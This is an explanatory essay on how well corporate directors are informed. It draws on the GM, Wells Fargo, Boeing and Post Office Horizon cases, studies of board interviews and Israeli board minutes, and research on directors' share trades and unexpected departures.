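In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so later investigators could not see why newer cars had a different accident record. GM staff noticed in 2007 that airbags were failing in Cobalts, and people outside the company connected the failures to the switch that same year. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that a jury might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem for so long. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two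 switches apart in 2013 and found that they differed, but GM took another ten months to recall the cars. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that even the committee that decided on recalls did not hear about the deaths at once, and that it waited for several months.

The directors heard nothing about the switch until February 2014. *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), the judge's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against them, quotes Valukas's findings that no single committee was responsible for all vehicle safety issues and that the board's reporting system did not require lawyers or engineers to tell it about serious defects. The information seems to have stopped well below the top. General Motors announced that its chief executive, Mary Barra, and its general counsel, Michael Millikin, learned of the problem only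 after the decision to recall the cars. The board treated the recall as routine when it was told. Its chair, Theodore Solso, could remember few details of the February discussion, according to Deadline Detroit's account of a *New York Times* interview.

The directors did receive reports on quality. General Motors' *Appellees' Answering Brief* (2015), filed on behalf of the company and its directors, points out that a board committee had reviewed a list of GM's top 25 risks, including major product problems and recalls. Figures from March 2010 showed that GM recalled about the same share of its cars as its competitors, or a smaller one, and that warranty claims had fallen for several years. But a recall rate leaves out defects that a company has not yet dealt with, so a company that is slow to recall its cars looks safer. The brief argues that falling warranty claims ruled this out. Claims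 are a poor measure of a rare and deadly fault, though, because a few dozen fatal crashes barely change a total that covers millions of cars.

If a director had asked in 2005 whether the Cobalt had a safety defect, management would probably have said no, honestly but mistakenly. By October 2010, GM's in-house lawyers had an evaluation of a crash in which the airbags had failed, with a warning about punitive damages, and they received a second such evaluation in July 2011. If a director had then asked for a list of fatal accidents that carried such a warning, the board might have heard about the airbags three years before the recall. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, had not been asking for such a list either. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, he told the Senate that he had since ordered staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial.

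Solso defended the directors by saying they had not grasped the scale of the problem at first because management had not either (Autoblog 2014, citing the *New York Times*). In court, the directors' lawyers argued that no board can foresee every piece of information it will later wish it had seen. Glasscock dismissed the case, holding that the shareholders had complained that GM should have had a better reporting system, "but not that it had no such system". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016).

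Some critics thought Valukas had been too kind to GM's leaders. The shareholders objected that he and his firm had a past relationship with GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, complained in a letter to him that he had left out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect, as well as reports from 2004 that revealed deaths. If the Center is right, the information got further up the company than Valukas found, but it may still not have reached the board.

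### Wells Fargo and the missing dismissals

Wells Fargo's retail business, the Community Bank, set sales targets so high that its leaders expected only half of its regions to meet them. Some employees responded by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. Four independent directors investigated with a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. They published their findings in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

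The board's audit committee had been receiving information about the problem since at least 2002, but it was easy to miss. The internal auditors' quarterly report was 50 to 150 pages long and covered many other subjects. It listed "sales integrity" cases alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and tellers who forced their cash drawers to balance. Most of the committee's quarterly books after 2005 had an executive overview, but until 2014 only two of those overviews mentioned sales conduct. The committee was mainly concerned with the accounts, and the false sales were too small to affect them materially.

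Some staff noticed that executives were softening the reports. In July 2012 Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, warned internal auditors and others of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, had questioned whether his draft for the audit committee made a rise in suspicious activity look much worse than it was. Bacon wrote that her objections were often "a classic case of minimizing the negative information" sent to executives. The auditors did not follow up, and one later said he had assumed Bacon was doing so.

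The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the sales abuses at Wells Fargo in December 2013. Two months later, managers included sales practices in a list of 19 noteworthy risks and rated that risk "High". They then assured the board that the situation was improving, and lowered the rating to "Medium" in February 2015. In May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank. Enrique Hernandez, the outside director who chaired the risk committee, asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and on sales practices more generally.

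John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, told the staff preparing material for the board to include the number of employees dismissed. A revised draft said that about 1% of the regional bank's employees had been dismissed in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and it was removed during a conference call. Everyone on the call who gave an interview claimed not to remember why. From the emails, the directors who investigated thought that Russ Anderson had most likely called the figure unreliable, with the support of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank. The head of internal investigations had already defended the data.

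| Date | Who received the figure | Dismissals for sales abuses | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230 | One investigation in 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2015 | No director | 1,229 and 1,293, including resignations | The whole Community Bank in 2013 and in 2014 |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 and 960, including resignations | The whole Community Bank in 2014 and in 2015 |
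| September 2016 | Full board, from a regulator's settlement | About 5,300 | January 2011 to March 2016 |

The figure of 230 was accurate, but it covered only one investigation, which had started in Southern California and looked for two kinds of abuse. Its threshold for falsifying customers' phone numbers was 50 changes in three months. The bank's full records showed 2,522 departures over the two years, 11 times as many. Directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, largely in Southern California. They still believed this in February 2016, when a board committee set Tolstedt's pay for the previous year.

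The risk committee had expressly asked for the total, so being willing to ask questions was not enough. Its members were unhappy with the answer, and Hernandez vigorously challenged the threshold of 50. They could also have asked whether the 230 included everyone, or asked the head of internal investigations directly, who had the figures ready. The directors concede in their report that the board should have insisted on more detailed plans from managers and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. The September 2016 figure should also have surprised audit committee members less than other directors, because they had known since May about nearly 2,300 departures in two years.

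Tolstedt refused to be interviewed for the investigation, and her lawyers rejected its findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The directors thought she had probably withheld the figures so she could deal with the problem in her own way, rather than to encourage abuse. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination over a memo to regulators that also left out dismissal figures.

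Wells Fargo's directors had an interest in blaming managers. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had largely ignored the board's own role in the scandal. House Financial Services Committee Republican staff later found "red flags everywhere", starting with an internal investigation in 2004. The shareholder adviser ISS recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*).

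### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The position of the 737 MAX's engines tended to push its nose up, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push it back down. The software relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Shareholders obtained Boeing's board papers and sued the directors. The main account of what the board knew is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), in which the judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of the case against the directors proceed. There had been no trial, so she had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true. According to The D&O Diary's summary (2021), the shareholders alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings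 between the two crashes.

According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board had no regular time for discussing it. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, and mostly passed on good news or discussed production and strategy. JD Supra notes that the shareholders also alleged that the directors overemphasized building the aircraft quickly. In 2016, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. Boeing's internal groups for reviewing safety concerns reported to managers and had no link to the board.

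Boeing's directors first discussed the Lion Air crash together more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional telephone call. Managers presented the crash largely as a public relations problem and as the result of the airline's mistakes. The board did not begin its own examination of the aircraft's safety until after the second crash, when it set up a committee.

It is hard to know what a director would have learned by asking, before October 2018, whether the new aircraft was safe. Many managers believed it was, and the US regulator had certified it. In November 2018, newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. This gave directors a specific question to ask four months before the second crash. GM's board had no comparable public warning about the ignition switch.

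The directors argued that they had overseen risk through the audit committee and through managers' updates on the 737 MAX. Zurn was not persuaded that this amounted to a system for monitoring safety. She applied the test that the Delaware Supreme Court had used in 2019 after a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, and relied heavily on what was missing from the board's papers. The law firm Weil (2021) quotes her as saying one could reasonably infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". This inference may be unfair to directors who discussed safety outside board meetings, but it is a reasonable way to find out whether safety was a regular agenda item, since minutes and agendas would normally record one.

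Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors settled the rest of the case without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or safety and to provide an ombudsman for employees' concerns. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether the allegations were true.

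### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 it showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted as a result, and by the end of September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, as Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal*.

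The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has not yet published its findings on what the Post Office board knew. It heard from 298 witnesses over 226 days, but the first volume of its report covers only the harm to victims and their compensation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) expected to need several more months to finish the other five volumes, which he will publish together. He must first warn the people and organisations he plans to criticise and consider their replies. Any account of the board's part is therefore provisional, but the hearings produced evidence about two documents.

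In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned in written advice that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about in Horizon. This cast doubt on past convictions. The Post Office's lawyers had the advice, but Alice Perkins and Paula Vennells, then the board's chair and the chief executive, told the inquiry that nobody had shown it to them.

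Tim Parker, an outside director who became chair of the Post Office in 2015, asked the barrister Jonathan Swift to review how it had handled complaints about its Horizon system. In early 2016, Swift recommended further work on the system and on past prosecutions. Parker did not give the review to the rest of the board. He defended this by saying that the general counsel had advised him to restrict it to protect legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice out of court.

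The other directors had reasons to ask for both documents. *Computer Weekly* had published branch operators' complaints about Horizon in 2009, and in July 2013 independent investigators reported publicly that two defects had affected 76 branches. A director could have asked to read the lawyers' written advice on whether earlier convictions were still safe, instead of accepting a summary from management, and could have spoken to some of the people who insisted they had taken nothing. Nigel Railton, the current chair, accepts in Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

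### How often managers leave a board uninformed

These four cases became famous because they ended in deaths, wrongful prosecutions or thousands of dismissals, so they cannot show how often managers leave a board uninformed. Suppose managers keep a serious warning from the board at 100 of 1,000 companies, and five of those 100 end in scandal. A researcher who studied only the scandals would find an uninformed board every time, and she would find the same if managers had withheld a warning at 900 of the companies. To tell these two situations apart, she would also need to examine companies that had no scandal, and few boards pay a law firm to search 35 million documents without one. When a manager does tell the board about a faulty part and the company recalls it within a month, outsiders rarely hear that the board was involved.

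Warnings also look easier to spot after a famous failure than they were at the time. Before 2014, Wells Fargo's managers typically sent the board a list of 20 to 40 major risks every quarter, most of which never became scandals. Directors had to choose among all these risks, whereas an investigator who already knows which one mattered can trace it back through ten years of papers.

Directors also have a reason to claim that nobody told them, because Delaware law requires them to respond to a red flag once they know about it. Documents written at the time are therefore stronger evidence than directors' later accounts. At Wells Fargo, emails and drafts show that someone deleted the 1% figure, and a participant in the May 2015 meeting wrote in an email that the committee felt blindsided by the dismissals. The evidence that directors believed only 200 to 300 employees had been dismissed comes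 mainly from what they recalled after the scandal broke.

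## What interviews, surveys and minutes show directors know

Investigations after a scandal reveal what a few boards missed. To find out what directors know at ordinary companies, researchers have interviewed them, surveyed them and read the minutes of their meetings. Interviews and surveys rely on directors' accounts of themselves. Minutes record what directors said and did in meetings, but not how much a silent director knew.

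### Early interviews

Myles Mace of Harvard Business School talked to directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) and concluded that they did not usually ask discerning questions. *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (Boivie, Withers and colleagues, 2021) quotes his finding that the effectiveness of a small company's board depended largely on how much its managers wanted competent directors and their advice. If so, directors probably learned about as much as the chief executive found useful.

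In their 1989 book, Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver found that boards mattered in a crisis but were less engaged in normal times. Such a board depends on managers to tell it that a crisis has begun. Twenty-five years later, Lorsch wrote that chief executives had held the real power more often than not, though he saw significant improvements since then.

Daily (1995) cites work from 1969 and 1983 suggesting that even outside directors who feel no obligation to the chief executive may struggle to challenge him, because most of what they know about the company comes from him. All of this work describes boards before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, so it cannot show how much directors know now.

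### British boards after Enron

In 2002 the UK government commissioned a review of non-executive directors, as outside directors are called in Britain. The resulting *Review of the role and effectiveness of non-executive directors* (Higgs, 2003) called their role "largely invisible and poorly understood". Roberts, McNulty and Stiles studied listed British companies for the review and published their findings in 2005. According to Aguilera (2005), they looked at how boards work instead of just counting who sits on them, and found that non-executives have to compromise between controlling executives and collaborating with them.

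Non-executives who focus too much on control may hear less. In Growth Business' *Beware the boardroom divide*, a commentator named Roberts describes chief executives who come to see non-executives as the investors' policemen. Their executive teams may then band together and rehearse what they will say at board meetings, so the outside directors hear one agreed account instead of each manager's own view. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts a similar result when a board is too independent.

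Higgs wanted at least half of the board, excluding the chair, to be independent, but he also wanted a strong group of executives on it. Outside directors can then question more than one manager, whereas most S&P 500 boards include only one. He also recommended that non-executives satisfy themselves that their information is good enough to make sound judgments. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for a director who has nothing to compare that information with.

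### Directors who do not see themselves as monitors

Boivie and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives of US public companies for about an hour each. All but two had served on a public company's board. Their average age was 64, and about a third were current or former chief executives.

Most of these directors described themselves as strategic partners of the chief executive. They thought they served shareholders best by helping managers make better decisions, and they almost never tried to vote a decision down. A minority preferred to keep more distance from management. In more than 1,000 pages of transcripts, nobody used the word "monitoring" to describe a director's duties.

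When the researchers asked directly about monitoring managers for dishonesty, directors said this was neither their role nor possible. They said information asymmetry made it hard to tell whether a particular action was right for the company. One director knew several members of Enron's board and thought they were good people whose managers had lied to them. A chief executive said he would need only one accomplice to steal $50 million from his company.

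They are probably right that a part-time director cannot catch a careful thief. But the failures at General Motors and Wells Fargo involved information that many employees had and nobody had hidden very well. A director who believes monitoring is impossible may not ask the questions that would uncover such information.

The directors accepted that they must replace a chief executive who performs badly. One said the board should support the chief executive until it needs to replace him. In Gordon's terms, they monitor performance much more willingly than they monitor controls. They also considered committee work necessary but routine, although the audit committee is where directors hear from auditors as well as managers.

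Politeness also limits what directors ask. Many saw board service as a way of giving something back and had little patience for conflict in a secondary part of their working lives. When asked about bad directors, they often described people who challenged the chief executive too aggressively. They welcomed respectful disagreement and expected one another to come prepared. But a director can read the whole board pack and still not ask why a figure is missing if the question would sound like an accusation.

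These interviews are good evidence of what directors believe their job is, but they do not test what directors know about their companies. The sample may also over-represent directors who trust chief executives. The researchers found many directors through university executive-education centres and asked them to recommend others, who may well have held similar views.

In an earlier review, *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), Boivie and three other researchers also doubt that directors can monitor managers effectively. They argue that directors have to obtain information, process it and share it with one another, and that each step can fail. The reviewers say in FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* that they examined almost 300 research articles and identified ten barriers. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, mentions two of them: directors lack time, and the chief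 executive often decides when, or even whether, they can visit the company's operations and question its managers. The review collects reasons why directors may know too little, but it doesn't measure how much they know.

### What the minutes record

Minutes are harder for directors to embellish than interviews, because someone writes them at the time and for another purpose. In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) used the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Their 2011 working paper of the same title describes the minutes, which cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and run to 4,758 pages from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They record what each person said, and nobody removed sensitive passages before handing them over.

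Schwartz-Ziv read all the minutes and classified 2,459 items. The directors made a decision on 1,422 of them and only heard an update on the other 1,037. The figures for individual subjects show that decisions were more common, although one passage of the working paper swaps the two totals and concludes that updates were.

About two-thirds of the items were supervisory, which Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach define as matters that a board checks but doesn't carry out itself, such as the accounts, audits and contracts. That share doesn't measure how much time directors spent scrutinising managers, because the category includes approving the minutes of the last meeting and choosing someone to chair the current one. It also excludes hiring and firing the chief executive, the strongest form of monitoring a board has.

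Managers presented more than one option in only 1% of decisions. Directors sometimes asked for alternatives, but usually wanted management's recommendation as well. At one company, people inside and outside the business disagreed about which assumptions to use in the accounts, leaving the board to choose between two sets. For several months the directors refused to choose and told the two sides to agree on one set.

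Directors asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items at the average company. The rate ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of decisions, or about one in 40. Both figures varied by subject:

| Subject | Number of items | Updates with no decision | Items on which directors asked for more | Decisions not fully in line with the chief executive |
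|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 685 | 48% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Business | 587 | 67% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Finance | 363 | 39% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Formal matters | 361 | 4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Personnel and benefits | 463 | 33% | 9% | 4.5% |

When all items are pooled instead of averaged by company, directors asked for more information on 11% of them, or about 13% if formal matters are left out. Each meeting covers several items, so the rate per meeting is higher. In 63% of meetings, directors at least once asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or did not fully support the chief executive.

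Directors had least influence over business matters. They heard two-thirds of these as updates, and they opposed the chief executive in only about two of the 192 business decisions. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive told the board about his negotiations for a replacement, chose the new partner himself and announced the choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another board in the study spent two meetings working out which employees should get company cars. Anyone can form an opinion about company cars, but the directors mostly lacked the chief executive's knowledge, which they needed to judge a strategic partner.

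### What a request for information means

A director may ask for more information because she knows too little or because she knows enough to notice what is missing. Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At the first, the chief executive reminded the directors that the board had approved a similar plan two years earlier, though many of them had joined since. A director asked how the cost of new employees would compare with the current cost. The chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once.

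At the second company, the chief executive gave the board a detailed breakdown of direct and indirect costs. The directors still wanted to know how the company would choose who could retire and which professions it would hire from, and they approved the plan only after getting answers at the next meeting. The better-informed board asked for more information. A low rate of requests may be a worse sign than a high one, because directors have less to question in a vague total than in a detailed breakdown.

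The study's statistical results are consistent with this. Boards whose directors had more executive experience asked for information more often. Boards with a larger proportion of outside directors asked less often, took fewer initiatives and opposed the chief executive less. With the number of directors attending held constant, each additional outside director was associated with about 22% lower odds of a request. But the chief executive cannot sit on these boards, and at most two members can be employees' representatives, so "outside" must mean something narrower here than it does at a US company. Directors were also not randomly assigned to boards, so the result shows only a correlation between outside directors and fewer requests.

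Minutes also don't show how often directors got the information they had asked for, because managers often supplied it outside the meeting. Managers can sometimes stop supplying even routine information for a while. One young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running daily operations, and the operational figures became so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

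### Why these companies may be unusual

The state wholly owned nine of the 11 companies and about half of the other two. Ministers appointed the directors, who had to have some connection to the ministers. Reappointment did not depend on how well the directors or the company performed. Directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors of privately held companies, who have more money at stake, to be more active.

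In other ways these boards had advantages over US ones. Israeli law barred the chief executive from serving on or chairing the board, although he attended nearly every meeting. The median board met 12 times a year, compared with eight for the S&P 500 in 2010. The boards averaged 8.4 members. The law also required the companies to operate on the same business considerations as companies without a government shareholder.

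Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the results probably apply more widely, because interviewers had found similar behaviour at large listed companies. In 1992, for instance, Lipton and Lorsch reported that directors almost always tried to avoid confronting the chief executive. This similarity makes it less likely that state ownership explains the low rate of opposition. It is weaker evidence about the 8% rate of requests, which the interviews did not measure. The rates also ranged from 1% to 21% across just 11 companies, so one or two different companies could have changed the average noticeably.

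### What directors say in surveys

Surveys cover many more companies than minutes do, but they mostly measure how satisfied directors are. The latest PwC and Corporate Board Member surveys suggest that many directors think their board could challenge managers better, and that many lack up-to-date figures between meetings. The surveys do not show how many directors could explain the company's strategy, name its main risks or describe how its industry is changing.

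A director's own rating of her understanding would not establish how much she knows either. She can judge whether a paper was clear, but not whether it left out something she has never heard of. If asked in early 2016, Wells Fargo's directors might have said they understood the bank's sales abuses, although they greatly underestimated the number of dismissals. Directors who know a business well may also rate themselves lower, because they are more aware of what they are missing.

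A better survey would ask directors factual questions and compare their answers with the company's records. It could ask how many workers were seriously injured last year, which product earns the most, or how far behind schedule the largest project is. If the chief executive gave the same wrong answer as the directors, the information would have gone wrong further down the company. If only the directors were wrong, the information had probably reached the chief executive but not the board. Companies have little reason to volunteer for this, since a poor result could help shareholders sue.

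Directors also need to know more than they used to. *NEDs reimagined* (2026), the report of a commission of the UK's Institute of Directors, points out that people now expect non-executives to contribute to strategy and culture as well as provide oversight, while cyber risk and new technology make companies more complex. A director may therefore understand more than her predecessor did in 2003 but fall further short of what the job requires.

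### Two explanations for a quiet board

When directors approve a proposal without asking questions, they may know too little to object, or they may have settled their objections before the meeting. The Israeli minutes show some objections being settled before the vote. Directors often disagreed during discussions, but those in the minority then often voted with the rest, so counting votes understates how much they disagreed.

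Boards may settle more matters in conversations that no minutes record. One executive told Boivie and colleagues about taking a new strategy to individual directors for advice before presenting a more finished version to the whole board. Some directors spoke to the chief executive at least every other week, mostly by telephone, so that nothing at the meeting would surprise them. Another executive preferred to discuss acquisitions in a session without minutes. A researcher reading these companies' minutes could mistake an active board for a passive one, especially on the largest decisions.

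Even directors who know enough to object may stay quiet because they fear the consequences. At two of the Israeli companies, the board wanted deep cuts in the annual budget. One board made the chief executive prepare a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved it unchanged because they were not prepared to risk losing him.

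An opposition rate of 2.5% does not contradict Adams and Ferreira's model, although Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach treat the rarity of opposition as evidence against such models. In the model, even a fully independent board might overrule the chief executive only very rarely. Opposition may also be rare because chief executives avoid proposing what they expect the board to reject. The finding that managers almost always present a single option is harder to reconcile with the model, in which directors can choose among projects.

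The two explanations can also both be true. A director who settles her doubts by telephone may be relying on what the chief executive tells her in that call. The call would explain why she is quiet at the meeting, but she may not have learned anything that management did not want her to know. Comparing a proposal's first and final drafts would show whether directors' private objections had changed it, but even a heavily revised proposal might rest on figures that only managers had checked.

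The minutes show that directors did not simply approve whatever they saw, since they took some action in most meetings. The minutes are much weaker evidence that directors were well informed about the business, because in discussions of it they mostly heard updates and hardly ever disagreed. What a quiet director does with her own money, such as selling her shares before bad news, may be a better sign of whether she knows more than she says.

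## What directors' share trades and resignations reveal

Most directors own shares in their company, and US law makes them report their trades. If the shares they buy regularly do better than the market, the directors probably know something that other investors don't. Executives trade the same shares, and directors who profit as much as executives probably know some of what the executives know. A director who knows of trouble can also leave the board.

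### How to measure a profitable trade

An abnormal return is the gain on a share beyond what the market earned over the same period. Suppose a director buys shares at $50 and they are worth $56 after 180 trading days, or about eight and a half months. If the market rose 5% in that time, her 12% gain includes an abnormal return of about seven percentage points. For a sale, the sign is reversed. If she sells at $50 and the price falls to $45 while the market rises 2%, the share has done 12 points worse than the market, so her abnormal return is 12 points.

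The main study of directors' share trades is Ravina and Sapienza's *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010). They subtracted the market's return from the share's return each day and compounded the differences. For example, if a share rises 2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, then falls 1% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, the differences are 1.5% and 0.5%, which compound to 1.015 × 1.005 − 1, or about 2%.

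Ravina and Sapienza studied 527,999 trades at 10,654 US companies from 1986 to 2003, excluding financial companies and utilities. Executives made 305,349 of these trades and independent directors made 196,211. Outside directors who owned more than 10% of the shares made the rest and were treated separately. About half of a typical company's independent directors traded in a given year, and the results don't cover directors who never traded.

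### What directors earn when they buy

Purchases are more informative than sales, because people sell shares for many reasons, such as buying a house or spreading their risks. Ravina and Sapienza compared executives and independent directors at the same company:

| Trading days after the purchase | Executives' abnormal return | Independent directors' abnormal return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.22% | 3.72% | 0.50 points |
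| 60 | 6.52% | 5.56% | 0.96 points |
| 90 | 7.92% | 6.91% | 1.01 points |
| 180 | 12.10% | 9.98% | 2.12 points |

After 180 days, independent directors had earned more than four-fifths of what executives earned. Some of these returns don't come from private information, because both groups tend to buy small companies and companies that look cheap relative to their assets, and such shares have historically beaten the market. Allowing for this reduces the executives' return to 8.72% at an average company, though the gap between the two groups stays at about 2.5 points. Both groups also buy after the price has fallen, which can be profitable without private information. But Ravina and Sapienza found in an earlier version of the study that buying 20 trading days sooner would have earned much less, so the buyers seem to have known when to act.

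Volatile companies are probably harder for outsiders to understand, so independent directors there might be expected to lag further behind executives. The figures support opposite conclusions about where directors know least, depending on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the executives' return. In the most volatile quarter of companies, executives earned 31.78% and independent directors 4.91 points less, the widest gap of the four groups, but the directors still earned about 85% of the executives' return. In the least volatile quarter, executives earned 0.95% and directors trailed by 0.74 points, so the directors missed most of the executives' return.

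### Weakly governed companies

Ravina and Sapienza also sorted companies by an index that counts provisions restricting shareholders' rights, such as takeover defences. A high score means weak governance. At companies with the highest scores (14 or more), executives earned about 21% on their purchases and independent directors earned 6.1 percentage points less. At companies with the lowest scores (5 or fewer), there was no gap. Ravina and Sapienza take this as a sign that directors are better informed at well-governed companies.

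The pattern is less regular than that summary suggests. The gap was 6.85 points at a score of 12, but at 13 the directors did slightly better than the executives. The absence of a gap at the best-governed companies is also hard to interpret, because executives there earned almost nothing beyond the market return, so there was almost no gain for directors to miss. Share prices may already have reflected what both groups knew, or both groups may have been more reluctant to trade on it.

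### Committee work and social ties

If directors learn about the company through their board work, audit committee members should trade better than others, because they see the most financial information. Ravina and Sapienza tested this with directors who met a strict standard of independence, with no past job, business dealings or family link at the company. In the published paper, those on the audit committee earned 1.89 points more than executives on the same committee, but the standard error is 5.89 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ravina and Sapienza had estimated the advantage at 3.21 points in their 2006 draft.

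Executives might also reward friendly directors with tips, in which case directors on the compensation committee, who set executives' pay, should do best. Instead, they earned 17.67 points less than executives on that committee. This counts against the explanation, but a gap that large in a small sample is hard to take literally. The evidence on attendance is also inconclusive, because directors who missed more than a quarter of meetings earned less at some holding periods but not at others.

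Social ties may matter more than committee seats to what directors learn. Cao, Dhaliwal, Li and Yang (2015) found that independent directors with social connections to the company's senior executives earned higher returns when they sold shares than those without such connections. Ravina and Sapienza similarly found that strictly independent directors earned 4.44 points less on their purchases than other outside directors, although the difference was not statistically significant. Directors who know the executives socially may therefore hear more, as Wintoki and Xi suggested when they studied the friends whom companies appointed after Sarbanes-Oxley. Their trades don't show whether they would use what they hear against an executive.

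### Sales before bad news

For monitoring, whether directors hear about trouble matters more than whether they hear good news, which managers are usually glad to share. Ravina and Sapienza found that neither executives nor independent directors gained much from their sales in general, so the researchers looked at sales in the 120 trading days before bad news, defined as the largest 10% of each company's price falls, adjusted for the market. These falls averaged 7.34% in a day. When only independent directors had sold, they earned an abnormal return of 3.31% after 180 days, compared with 5.13% for executives when only executives had sold.

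This definition is so broad that the result is weak evidence. It produces more than two million pieces of bad news, or about 200 for each company, so most sales come before several of them. The analysis counts almost three million sales, although executives and independent directors made only about 330,000 in the whole sample, so it counts each sale about nine times on average. It counts a sale more often when more sharp falls follow it, which would raise the average return even if the sellers had known nothing about the bad news in advance.

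Earnings restatements, which correct a company's past accounts, are a better test because they are rare and serious. Ravina and Sapienza examined sales within 40 trading days of a restatement. After 30 days, executives had an abnormal return of 5.26%, and independent directors did 6.04 points better. After 180 days, directors had earned 4.87% and executives 4.06%, according to the paper's text. But its table shows directors 0.81 points behind executives, which would make their return 3.25%. The test covers only 339 sales, some of them made after the restatement was announced. It suggests that some directors expected trouble, but it cannot show how many.

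### What a profitable trade leaves open

An outside director can earn as much from trading shares as the chief executive does, even when he is hiding something from her. Suppose both know that orders are rising, but only he knows about a faulty part that will injure customers in three years. Both buy shares, the orders push up the price, and both earn 10% in 180 days. Their equal profits show that she knew about the orders, but not whether she knew about the part. At General Motors, the senior executives apparently did not know about the faulty ignition switch either, so comparing their trades with the directors' would have revealed nothing about it.

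Directors also cannot legally trade on significant information that the public lacks, and many companies ban trading in the weeks before they announce results. Bettis, Coles and Lemmon found in 2000 that more than 90% of the companies they studied restricted insiders' trades. Ravina and Sapienza found very few sales before bad earnings announcements, and those sales were small. A director who learns of a fraud may keep her shares because selling could send her to prison. The trades directors do make probably reflect a general sense of how the business is doing.

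Some directors may profit by copying executives' trades without knowing the reasons for them. Ravina and Sapienza doubt this, because directors often sold before a price fall when no executive had sold. Their reasoning is fair for sales, but it does not cover purchases. Copying has become easier since August 2002, when insiders had to start reporting most trades within two business days.

The data end in 2003, before most companies had to comply with the new board rules. The rules on trading have also changed since then. Since 2023, for example, directors who use a prearranged trading plan have had to wait at least 90 days before their first trade under it. Trades made under these plans now reveal less about what a director knows on the day of the trade.

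### Departures that nobody expected

Directors run much less legal risk by leaving a board than by selling shares. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010, during which 7,154 left. Most departures were routine. Reaching age 70 roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving, and a new seat on another board or poor attendance also raised it.

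Fahlenbrach and colleagues used these characteristics to estimate how likely each director was to remain. In one version they added the company's recent performance and any change of chief executive, so that they would not count directors whom a company had pushed out after a bad year. They called a departure a surprise if the director's estimated chance of remaining was above 75%, as it was for about 30% of departures.

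They describe the 75% as the chance of staying one more year, but that cannot be quite right, because about 92.5% of directors stayed in any given year and nearly every departure would then have been a surprise. The figure is probably the chance of lasting from appointment until that point. If so, most of the surprise departures came within directors' first few years, before they had much time to learn about the company.

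Trouble was more common after surprise departures:

| Event in the next 12 months | Share of all company-years | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement due to irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| A month with an extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
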